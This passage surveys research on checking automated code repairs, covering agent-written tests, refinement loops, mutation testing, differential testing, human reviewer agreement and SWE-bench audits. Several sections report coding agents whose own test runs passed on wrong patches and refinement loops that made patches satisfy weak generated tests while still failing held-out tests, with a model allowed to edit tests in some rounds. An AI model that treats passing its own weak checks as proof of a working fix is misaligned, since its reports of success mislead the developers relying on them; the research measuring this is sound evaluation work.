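The commercial agents rarely needed to run code to find the fault. In the tasks they resolved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way. They made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts, so feedback often led to no revision.

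In the failed cases, the agents' own checks often passed. Claude Code ran tests after its first edit in 80 of these cases, and at least one run passed in 65 of them (81%). Codex did so in 52, and at least one run passed in every case. These shares are approximate because the paper's tables give different numbers of failed cases. They also overstate the evidence the agents had that their repairs worked, since a single passing run of an old test counted. Still, the agents' checks evidently missed many faults that the official tests caught.

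This may be partly because many of the tests agents write check very little. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the test files that five models wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a task it went on to resolve, they contained an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions. A printed value can help a model understand the program, but the model has to judge for itself whether the value is right.

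Writing more tests doesn't seem to help much either. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions given to each model:

| Model | Instruction | Resolved before, of 500 | Resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
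| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was significant. GPT-5.2 resolved the same number of tasks in both conditions, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. Much of that could be ordinary variation, because each condition had only one run per task. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests, but the confidence interval for the change in its resolve rate runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests may have helped. All the models could still run the repository's existing tests.

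### When the test shares the patch's mistake

When a patch and its test share a misreading of the specification, a repair loop that relies on the test can reject a correct patch as well as accept a wrong one. Suppose a model takes the parcel tariff's "each started kilogram" to mean the nearest kilogram. It writes the round patch and a test that expects fee(2.7) = 6 and fee(2.2) = 5. The test fails on the original code, which charges 5 at 2.7 kg, and passes on the round patch, as a good test should. But the correct ceil patch fails the test because it charges 6 at 2.2 kg.

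Misreadings of this kind are common, but they are not the only cause of failed patches. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examines 188 failed attempts by coding agents and reports that 127 of them contained a false claim whose correction might have prevented a defect in the patch. Of these claims, 33.5% concerned the requirements, and most of the others concerned the existing code or how the fix would work.

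In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patch passes a model-written test but is still wrong. For 449 Python tasks, they took patches from Agentless and tests from e-Otter++, two existing systems, with both using the same model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. When a patch failed its generated test, they ran a refinement loop of up to 15 attempts to make the two agree.

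| Model and stage | Patches that passed the generated tests | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall rates rose only slightly because most of the patches had passed before the loop began. Claude's loop made 22 more patches pass their tests, but 14 of these failed the held-out tests. One of the remaining eight had already been correct, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so 220 attempted refinements resolved a net five more tasks. The loop worked only on patches that had failed their tests, and these tasks were probably harder than average, which may explain part of the high failure rate.

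For example, the admin page of the web framework Django displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double ones. The generated test checked one ordinary value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. After refinement, the patch converted such values correctly, but it displayed the placeholder for an empty field when a value had no valid JSON form. The held-out test included such a value and required its contents to appear.

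Hiding the test from the model did not solve the problem, because a pass-or-fail signal is enough for a loop to keep going until it satisfies a bad test. When Claude received the pass-or-fail result and some debugging information, the loop made 18 patches pass, five of them correct. Without the debugging information, it made 14 pass, six of them correct. GPT-4o's correct patches fell from nine to five in both versions. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, but in each of them more than half of the newly passing patches were wrong.

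This study also let a model choose in each round whether to change the code or the test, so the tests were not a fixed specification. In 18 of the 22 cases the model changed only the code, so edits to the tests can't explain most of the overfitting.

Ahmed and colleagues then gave the loop the benchmark's real tests for the new behaviour. With Claude, 13 of the 223 patches that passed these tests still failed regression tests, as did 22 of 194 with GPT-4o. These rates are much lower than before, partly because the loop now had access to some of the tests used for grading. The remaining failures show that a patch can pass reliable tests of the new behaviour and still break existing behaviour.

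### Using generated tests to choose among patches

A system can also use generated tests to select from finished patches. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) turned SWE-bench into a benchmark in which a model has to write a fail-to-pass test for each issue. They also had SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, write both patches and tests, and kept only the patches that passed all the generated tests.

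Of the patches the filter kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without it. But it kept only 20% of the correct patches. The filter is useful if a person has to review every patch, but it is a poor way to decide which patches need more work.

Mündler and colleagues also found evidence against misreading as the main cause of failure. Out of 276 tasks, SWE-agent fixed 50 and wrote a successful test for 44, but it did both on only seven, when chance alone would give about eight. If misread issues had caused most of the failures, the agent should have tended to fail at both jobs on the same tasks. With GPT-4, other difficulties seem to have mattered more, such as finding the right code or writing a test that ran at all.

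Newer models write much better tests. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests against 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks. To pass its strictest measure, joint validation, a test suite must reproduce the issue (as a fail-to-pass test does), accept every correct patch, and reject every wrong one.

| Model | Reproduced the issue | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation |
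|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The figure of 9.21% sounds worse than it is because each task has about 133 patches on average, and a single wrong verdict fails the task. Lu and colleagues also removed the tasks whose issues were easy to reproduce, and they labelled the patches with the benchmarks' official tests, which contain errors. It is more worrying that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected or gave no verdict on half of the correct patches.

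If half of 100 patches were correct, tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates would pass about 25 correct patches and at most six wrong ones. A patch that passed would have about an 80% chance of being correct, so the tests are a good way to choose one patch from many. But a repair loop could send the 25 or so correct patches that failed back to the model for unnecessary changes.

One task shows how a test can both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. In the web server Caddy, a setting called `default_bind` failed when it listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. It also required an error when the setting was empty, although the issue did not include that requirement. The test reproduced the issue but accepted about a third of the wrong patches and only 49.1% of the correct ones.

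Some tests are too weak to detect broken code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. The test used a case in which every message had already been seen, so the correct result was 0. It therefore still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

### A fixed test from a separate agent

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents to write the patch and the test, to try to keep the patch from influencing the test. The test agent sees the issue and the original code, but no patch. It submits a test, the command that runs it and a description of the behaviour it checks. An ordinary program, the harness, runs the test on the original code and accepts the test only if it runs properly and fails. The agent has up to five tries, and after that the test stays fixed.

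The repair agent writes its first patch without any test. If the patch fails the fixed test, the agent sees the output but not the test's source. It can then revise only the program's code, for up to five rounds. The harness submits the first patch that passes. If the test agent never produced an acceptable test, the harness submits the original patch for grading.

Tao and colleagues ran this system on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen-3.5-35B in both roles, before and after training each agent for its role. They also replaced the system's tests with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol or with the benchmark's hidden fail-to-pass tests. In the table, good tests are those that were fail-to-pass.

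| Source of the test | Good tests | Resolved, untrained repair agent | Resolved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The loop and its limits were the same in every row with a test, so extra attempts alone can't explain why some tests raised the resolve rate and others lowered it. The content of the feedback clearly mattered, but part of the difference is harm from bad tests, which can cause the agent to revise correct patches. Tao and colleagues also did not test blind resampling, and they acknowledge that the comparison with no test is not matched for computation. A fresh attempt without feedback might have matched the 4.3-point gain from adding the trained test agent to the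 trained repair agent.

The last row most resembles a developer giving the agent a failing test. There, the untrained repair agent gained 8.2 points, far more than the 1.25 points that Lin and colleagues found for unrestricted execution. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and in this one the final grade included the tests that had guided the repair, so some of the gain could be overfitting. But the contrast supports the idea that finding a good test is a large part of the difficulty.

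Results with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles point the same way:

| Task set | No test | Generated test | Benchmark's fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

On Pro, the generated tests produced very little of the gain possible with the real tests. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because each generated test covers one behaviour, while the median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for the median Verified task.

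Keeping the agents separate stops the repair agent from adjusting the test to suit its patch, but both agents can still misread the issue in the same way. The harness would accept the parcel test based on a misreading, because it fails on the original code, and the test would stay in place for every revision.

Training Qwen for the two jobs raised its overall result from 61.2% to 72.6%. Of this gain of 11.4 points, 7.1 came from better first patches and only 4.3 from revising them. Tao and colleagues also varied how they trained the repair agent, always using the trained test agent's tests for the final evaluation:

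| Training of the repair agent | First patch | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair training | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Training with test feedback, no bonus for a correct first patch | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Training with test feedback and the bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| The same, but with generated tests instead of the benchmark's during training | 67.6% | 70.9% |

Without the bonus, the agent's first patches were worse, perhaps because it had learned to rely on later feedback. Training on generated tests lowered the final result by 1.7 points, which fits the view that faulty tests also reinforce wrong behavior. These differences are small, and a second training run might change their order.

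Training the test agent had a larger effect on the tests themselves. Training on 5,000 examples from a stronger model first raised the share of good tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%, with the highest rewards for tests that also separated correct patches from wrong ones. All the training used Python projects. On other languages, the share of good tests was 66.7% for Rust and 58.3% for C++, but only 26.1% for C and 2.4% for Java.

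## How to measure whether a repair preserves behaviour

A repair that preserves behaviour corrects the program's output on the inputs it got wrong and keeps the output correct on the inputs it got right, so measuring it takes more than one number. The patched program can't be equivalent to the faulty one, because the bug would still be there.

### Conformance, preservation and repair rate

Let D be the set of permitted inputs, and let S(x, y) be true if the specification accepts y as the output for input x. Call the faulty program F and the patched program P. Let R be the inputs in D that F handles correctly, meaning that S(x, F(x)) is true, and let W be the rest of D.

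| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Conformance | S(x, P(x)) is true for every x in D |
| Preservation | S(x, P(x)) is true for every x in R |
| Strict preservation | P(x) = F(x) for every x in R |
| Repair rate | The share of inputs x in W for which S(x, P(x)) is true |

A patch is correct if it conforms to the specification, which means it must preserve the program's behaviour on every input in R and reach a repair rate of 100%. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a patch that leaves the code unchanged preserves behaviour on every input in R but has a repair rate of 0%.

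The parcel code shows how the measures separate patches that the tests cannot. Take the 50 weights from 0.1 to 5.0 kg in steps of 0.1. The faulty code is right on 23 of them, namely the 20 weights up to 2 kg and the whole weights 3, 4 and 5. It is wrong on the other 27. All four patches below pass the carrier's four tests:

| Patch | Repaired, of 27 | Preserved, of 23 | Wrong fees left, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
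| Return 6 at exactly 2.5 kg | 1 | 23 | 26 |
| Charge a flat 6 above 2 kg | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| round patch | 15 | 23 | 12 |
| ceil patch | 27 | 23 | 0 |

The round patch has a repair rate of 56% and breaks nothing that already worked. It corrects the fee for weights in the upper half of each kilogram but still undercharges at 2.1 to 2.4 kg, 3.1 to 3.4 kg and 4.1 to 4.4 kg. The flat fee is worse in that it introduces new errors, undercharging parcels of 4 and 5 kg that the faulty code had priced correctly.

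These figures assume exact decimals, and floating-point arithmetic can change them. In Python, 100 items of 0.07 kg come to 7.000000000000001 kg. The ceil patch counts the excess as a started kilogram and charges 11, while the faulty code correctly charges 10. If the program took a list of items instead of a weight, the ceil patch would break a case that used to work.

The repair rate also depends on which inputs are used to calculate it. With weights in whole grams over the same range, the faulty code is wrong on 2,997 inputs. The round patch adds 0.01 before rounding, so it charges correctly from about 490 grams above each whole kilogram. It repairs about 1,530 of these inputs, or 51% instead of 56%. For most programs, D is too large to enumerate, so any repair rate is an estimate from a sample. That estimate means little unless the researcher states how the sample was drawn.

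Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, divide the inputs in the same way to separate patches that introduce regressions from patches that are only incomplete. One input whose result gets worse proves that a patch introduces a regression, but testing cannot prove that a patch is only incomplete, because that would require showing that no input got worse.

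### When strict preservation asks too much

Each parcel has only one correct fee, so strict and ordinary preservation coincide. They differ when the specification accepts several outputs. Suppose a shop's program must list the three cheapest carriers and may list equally cheap ones in any order. A patch that fixes a pricing bug might also swap two tied carriers. The swap violates strict preservation but not the specification.

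Strict preservation is still attractive because a program can check it by comparing outputs, without using the specification. But when the outputs differ, somebody has to decide whether the old output was right. The flat-fee patch and the faulty parcel code produce different outputs for 20 of the 50 weights. The patch is right for nine of these, the faulty code is right for two, and both are wrong for the other nine.

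Ordinary preservation can also be too weak a requirement. If other software relies on the order of the tied carriers, swapping them will break that software, even though the specification allows the swap. The remedy is to add the order to the specification before the repair begins.

### Equivalence modulo tests

Even when the developer's own fix is available, no general procedure can decide whether a patch is equivalent to it. For any program Q, we can write one program that returns 5 and another that runs Q and then returns 5. These two programs are equivalent exactly when Q stops. A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair of programs would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For a particular pair, a proof of equivalence may still be possible.

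Running the tests can settle the substitute that Ugare and Chandra use, equivalence modulo tests. If T is the set of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests of a SWE-bench task, the condition for two patches P1 and P2 is

`for every test t in T: P1 passes t exactly when P2 passes t`

Equivalence modulo tests is much weaker than equivalence of behaviour. Two patches that fail the same test with different wrong outputs count as equivalent. The developer's fix passes every test, so a patch is equivalent to it modulo tests exactly when the patch is plausible, meaning that it also passes every test. The definition therefore measures preservation no better than running the tests does. It is useful for grading a model's reasoning about code, because it gives a definite answer to compare against.

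Ugare and Chandra tested whether a model could predict, without running the repository's code, if two patches would produce the same test results. This would greatly reduce the resources needed for feedback. They chose 170 difficult pairs of patches, including some that looked alike but had different test results. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned freely, and 88.8% when it had to fill in a template with premises, a trace of each test and a conclusion. Using the template increased the number of steps per pair from 10 to 28. With the template, the model recognised 93.0% of the equivalent pairs but only 82.9% of the pairs that differed.

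One pair of patches shows why the template helped. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year in Django. One of them called `format`, and without the template, the model concluded that both would print the same digits. But the patched file defines its own `format`, which is used instead of Python's built-in function and takes a date rather than a number, so this patch crashes. The model found the error when the template required it to trace the call.

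In a second test, the model compared 200 agent-written patches with the developers' fixes and could read the tests. It predicted the test result correctly for 93.0% of the patches, compared with 87.0% for the same agent without the template and 73% for a simple measure of text similarity. Half of these patches were correct. If nine in ten were correct instead, and the error rate were 7% for correct and incorrect patches alike, about 40% of the patches the model rejected would be correct. The round patch passes the tests, so even a perfect predictor of test results would accept it.

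### Looking for inputs that expose a patch

Differential testing runs two programs on inputs outside the existing tests and checks whether their outputs differ. Xin and Reiss's tool, DiffTGen, compares the faulty program with the patched one. It marks the places where the patch could make execution diverge and uses EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, to search for inputs that reach them. When the outputs differ, an oracle decides which is right. In the experiments, the oracle was the developer's fixed program.

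One bug was in a function that turns text such as "yes" or "true" into a truth value. It crashed on "tru" because the code for three-character text continued into the code for four-character text. The repair tool Nopol stopped the crash by loosening a condition that checked for a capital Y. After that, any three-character text ending in "es" counted as a yes. DiffTGen took 3.8 minutes to find the input "@es", which the faulty program had handled correctly and the patched one did not.

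Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools, of which they judged 10 correct and 79 probably incorrect. DiffTGen exposed 39 of the 79 as incorrect, taking about seven minutes per patch. For 34 of the 39, it found an input that the original program handled correctly and the patched program did not. For the other five, it found only inputs that both programs handled incorrectly. The remaining 40 patches are undecided, since failing to find a counterexample does not show that none exists. Running 30 searches of one minute each exposed 39 patches, while a single 30-minute search exposed 27.

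DiffTGen can miss incomplete repairs because it examines only inputs on which the faulty and patched programs give different outputs. The round patch gives a different price from the faulty parcel code on 15 of the 50 weights, and all 15 prices are correct. Its 12 errors are on weights where both programs give the same price, so DiffTGen could never show that the patch is wrong.

Comparing the patch directly with a correct program avoids this. If a tester draws ten of the 50 weights at random, with repeats allowed, and checks the round patch against the tariff at each one, the chance of missing all 12 errors is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%.

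Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, tested this approach, called random testing with ground truth, on 638 patches for Defects4J bugs from 14 repair systems. The repair systems' developers had labelled 257 patches correct and 381 overfitting. EvoSuite and Randoop generated about 4.5 million tests, whose expected results came from the versions fixed by the programs' own developers. Ye and colleagues ran the tests three times on those fixed versions and discarded any that failed. A patch that failed any remaining test counted as overfitting.

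The tests exposed 274 (72%) of the 381 patches labelled overfitting, while DiffTGen exposed 143 of them. Part of the difference arises because DiffTGen compares only output values, so it misses crashes and exceptions. For example, the repair tool CapGen produced two patches that inserted the right statement one or two lines too early. On some inputs the patched program ran out of memory, so DiffTGen had no values to compare. A person reading the patch would be unlikely to notice the fault either.

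The results for the 257 patches labelled correct are more surprising. Of these, 160 had the same code as the developer's fix, and they passed every test. Among the other 97, the tests flagged 16. Ten of the 16 turned out to be wrong labels, and the researchers who had originally called those patches correct agreed in every case. The other six were false alarms:

- One test used a negative number as a measure of accuracy, which makes no sense for that program. The input was outside D.
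- Two patches raised the required exception, but from a different function.
- One patch computed a logarithm that differed from the developer's only in the final digit, because the developer's version looked the value up in a table.
- Two cases came from limitations in the developer's own fix. Ye and colleagues thought that one of these patches was arguably better than the fix.

In the middle two groups, strict comparison imposed requirements that the specification did not. In the last group, the reference program represented the specification poorly.

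Ye and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3%. This makes the test look better than it is, because the 160 patches identical to the developer's code had no real chance of failing. Among the 87 correct patches that differed from the developer's code, the rate is 6.9%. About four in ten alarms on patches labelled correct are likely to be false. The alarms are reliable enough to show which labels need a second look, but rejecting every flagged patch automatically would discard some good ones.

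### Judging a patch without the developer's fix

While a bug is still open, there is no corrected program to compare a repair with. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between auditing a benchmark, where the developer's fix is available, and checking a new repair, which requires a substitute for that fix.

*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* tries to replace it with a comparison of how the program runs. The method, PATCH-SIM, assumes that a correct patch hardly changes the execution of tests that already passed but clearly changes the execution of tests that failed. It records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. The distance between two sequences a and b is

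`distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)`

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of statements that appears in both in the same order. If a test executed 10 statements before the patch and 12 after it, with 9 in common, the distance is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25.

PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if it changes the execution of any passing test by a distance of 0.25 or more, or by at least as much as it changes the failing tests' executions on average. It also generates new inputs to get more tests. Since it has no oracle for these inputs, it assumes that each one would pass or fail like the existing test whose execution it most resembles.

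The assumption held fairly well. Correct patches had an average distance of 0.02 on passing tests and 0.19 on failing ones, while incorrect patches had 0.25 and 0.33. PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of 29 correct ones. But with only 29 correct patches, a true rejection rate of up to about 10% could have produced no rejections. The method also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers, or 8.2%. In ten of those 16 cases, the program behaved almost as before but reached the result through different statements, for example by calling another function that does the same job.

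PATCH-SIM would not work on the parcel code, which computes the fee in a single line. If the trace identifies statements by their position, every test runs the same sequence before and after the patch, so all the distances are 0. PATCH-SIM would then reject the correct ceil patch as well as the round patch, because the traces of the passing tests change as much as the trace of the failing one.

PATCH-SIM did less well in a later reassessment on different patches, summarised by Wu and colleagues, where it rejected 210 of 493 overfitting patches and 3 of 10 correct ones. Losing a correct patch matters most when it is the only one for that bug. In a study of ten repair tools, also reported in Wu and colleagues' audit, the first-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without a filter but in only 127 after filtering with PATCH-SIM. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the count to 185 by removing wrong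 patches that had ranked above correct ones.

### How far human reviewers agree

Many studies rely on people to judge which patches are correct, often the people who built the repair tool. Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, checked how consistent such judgements are. They had 35 professional developers, with an average of 3.5 years' experience, review 189 patches from eight repair tools, with five developers reviewing each patch. The reviewers saw each patch beside the original developer's fix, with the failing test and the source code, and answered whether the two patches were semantically equivalent.

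| | All five agree | All agree, ignoring "I don't know" | Majority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 95 | 132 | 152 |
| Correct | 23 | 23 | 35 |
| Total | 118 | 155 | 187 |

All five reviewers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%). In the table, reviewers seem to find it harder to agree that a patch is correct than that it is incorrect. Of the 35 patches that a majority called correct, 12 (34%) had at least one reviewer who called them incorrect. Only about 20 of the 152 patches that a majority called incorrect had this kind of open disagreement. This is probably because one bad input is enough to show that a patch is wrong, while a reviewer who accepts a patch has to be confident about every input.

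Reviewers can also agree on a label that is wrong. Ye and colleagues describe a patch for a charting library that three repair tools had each produced. One tool's team had labelled it correct, another overfitting and the third unknown. The independent reviewers in the study by Le and colleagues had called it overfitting, but two of the original teams concluded that it was correct after discussing it with Ye and colleagues.

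The reviewers also compared each patch with the developer's fix, which is a narrower test than whether it meets the specification, because a patch can differ from that fix and still be acceptable. None of the reviewers maintained the programs, so they were poorly placed to judge which differences the projects would tolerate.

### Mutation testing measures the tests

Mutation testing estimates how much evidence a passing test suite provides. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small artificial bug, and runs the tests on every copy. The share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test measures how sensitive the suite is to such bugs.

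Suppose the tool mutates the ceil patch for the parcel code. If it changes the base fee from 5 to 6, the first test fails. If it changes `w - 2` to `w - 2.1`, all four tests still pass, but the code now undercharges at 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1 kg. The carrier can catch this mutant by adding a test for a weight just above a whole kilogram.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used mutation testing to see whether the tests agents add to their patches are worth keeping. They put 1,962 mutants into patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the patches had passed the official tests.

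| Tests | Mutants detected |
|---|---|
| Existing regression tests in the same files | 45.6% |
| Tests added by the agent | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's official tests | 77.1% |

The official tests missed nearly a quarter of the mutants, even though these bugs were in the code that the patch had just changed. The agents' tests caught 102 of the mutants that the official tests missed. This result is more favourable to agent-written tests than the earlier finding that many of them mostly print values, but the models here were newer and the study counted only tests included in successful patches.

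A high mutation score does not show that the patch is correct. Mutants are made by changing the patched program, so a test that expects the patch's mistakes can still detect the mutants. For example, a test that expects the wrong fee the round patch charges at 2.2 kg would catch a mutant that charges the right fee there.

### Why patch size is a poor substitute

A small patch seems safer than a large one because it changes less code. Goel and colleagues measured patch size for 18 models working through GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% were to documentation. Excluding tests and documentation, the median model changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developer.

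Size doesn't show whether a change was necessary, so Goel and colleagues measured that separately. They split each successful patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the official tests. If a test failed, the patch needed the block. The score for a patch is

`necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks`

Over 6,728 patches, the agents' code averaged a score of 0.887 and the developers' averaged 0.864. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, the scores were 0.797 and 0.785. By this measure, the agents did not over-edit more than the developers.

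However, gaps in the tests can make needed code look unneeded. When all the developers' blocks were pooled, a third of their code counted as unneeded under the tests. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, in which a model wrote extra inputs to see whether undoing a block changed the program in the same way that the developer's patch had. Under this check, only 3% of the developers' code was unneeded, and the agents fell 4.5 points behind the developers instead of leading by 2.3. The stricter check favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard. Still, the result reverses depending on which check is used, so it can't support a firm conclusion about who over-edits.

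More importantly for preservation, when Goel and colleagues probed the unneeded code blocks with new inputs, 89% of them changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an exception. The official tests did not check these changes, so each could be a regression, an improvement or a change that does not matter to anyone.

Trimming the patch is risky for the same reason. An automatic procedure removed every block that neither the agent's tests nor the repository's regression tests required. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches stopped solving their task. Asking the model to review its own patch and drop what it couldn't justify broke only 1.8% of the patches, but it found only about a third of the unneeded code.

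The result is similar for older repair tools. In the PATCH-SIM study, a limit on edit size strict enough to remove 56% of the incorrect patches would also have removed at least two thirds of the correct ones. In the parcel example, the round patch and the ceil patch each change one line.

### Reporting each check separately

Each method detects different faults, so a single combined success rate hides which checks the repairs passed. *OdinEval* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of successive checks side by side for a benchmark of 168 bugs in programs written in Odin, a systems programming language. Each model had one attempt per bug and no test feedback.

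| Model | Patch applies | Passes the test for the bug | Fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 100.0% | 93.5% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100.0% | 94.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 90.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 100.0% | 96.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Max | 99.4% | 90.5% | 48.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 93.5% | 88.7% | 45.8% |

Qwen3.8-Max ranked first on the test for the bug but tied for fourth on full resolution, which also requires the patch to pass regression checks. Nearly half of its patches apparently fixed the reported symptom but failed something else. That would be a failure to preserve behaviour, although Xie and colleagues do not break down the causes.

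Wu and colleagues propose a fuller record, based on 33 studies and audits of patch correctness. It describes the evidence for each verdict along five dimensions. The right-hand column shows what an auditor might write about the round patch:

| Dimension | What to record | Entry for the round patch |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and what the repair process saw of them | Four tests from the carrier, all visible; none held out |
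| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and features the tests cover | 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 kg; nothing heavier |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and whether the patch shares that source | Worked out from the tariff, independently of the patch |
| Execution integrity | Versions, skipped tests, errors and repeated runs | All four tests ran and passed |
| Label adjudication | Who decided whether the patch is correct, and on what grounds | Incorrect: charges 5 at 2.2 kg, where the tariff requires 6 |

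The entries can't be added up into a score, because a perfect record of how the tests ran doesn't make up for having no test between 2 and 2.5 kg.

Under the protocol, researchers should also keep visible and held-out tests apart and state exactly what the model saw, whether that was a test's source, an error message or only a pass or fail result. They should report the number of repair rounds and candidate patches, because a hundred candidates offer more chances to fit a weak test than one does.

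Results should include "uncertain" verdicts. In PatchDiff, an audit of SWE-bench patches, reviewers could not decide 51 of the 77 suspicious cases they examined. Forcing such cases into "correct" or "incorrect" makes a result look more precise than it is. Researchers can give a range instead. Meng and colleagues left 10 of the 100 EviACT patches they inspected unclassified, so the share of correct patches in that sample lies between 78% and 88%.

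A detection rate depends on which patches are counted. Le and colleagues ran DiffTGen and Randoop on their 189 patches, and the tools together flagged 51, or 27%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 72% that Ye and colleagues report, because the 189 included correct patches, while the 72% refers only to patches labelled overfitting. The two studies also used different generators and time limits. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. Wu and colleagues describe a collection of 1,905 overfitting patches and 83 correct ones, on which a filter that rejected everything would be 96% accurate but useless. They recommend separately reporting the share of incorrect patches detected and the share of correct patches kept.

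### Cost and reliability

These checks take a lot of time. Ye and colleagues spent about 280 hours of computing on their 638 patches, nearly nine tenths of it on generating tests. Other researchers can reuse such tests, and those from an earlier study exposed 219 of the 381 overfitting patches without any new tests being generated. A team fixing a new bug has no existing tests of this kind to reuse. PATCH-SIM usually took five to ten minutes per patch. The human review by Le and colleagues required 945 judgements.

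Running extra tests during the search can also reduce the number of correct repairs. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which larger test suites reduced overfitting but also led to fewer correct fixes, because running the tests took time the tool needed to try other patches. Feeding back tests that expose bad patches may stop a tool from producing them but seldom lead it to correct ones. When Xin and Reiss gave DiffTGen's new tests to the repair tools for 39 bugs, the tools stopped producing wrong patches for 36 of them but found a correct patch for only one. For 33 of the 36, the tools could not have expressed a correct patch.

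A team can save effort by running the quick checks on every patch and keeping human review for risky changes and patches on which the checks give conflicting results. To choose which checks to use, the team needs to know how many new faults each one finds, how many correct patches it rejects and how long it takes, but few studies report all three.

Nobody has yet tested whether two people would fill in the five-dimensional profile the same way. Wu and colleagues checked their coding of the 33 studies among themselves but did not have independent raters repeat it. They also have no evidence that the profile leads to better decisions or saves reviewers any work. Five developers were unanimous on only 62% of patches when asked a yes-or-no question, so reviewers may also disagree on five descriptive entries. Wu and colleagues suggest an experiment that keeps the set of patches fixed and adds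 one check at a time, recording which check first exposes each fault and which correct patches each check rejects.

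## What audits of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro found

When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023, language models could resolve very little of it. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the leaderboards of December 2024. On these, the original system with Claude 2 resolved 3% of SWE-bench Lite, and the best agent resolved 55% of SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.0% and 95.5% on Verified, according to R&D World (2026).

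Scale AI, a data company, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives newer models' scores on Epoch AI's software engineering index, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. These are index points, not percentages of tasks, so they can't be compared with scores on either benchmark.

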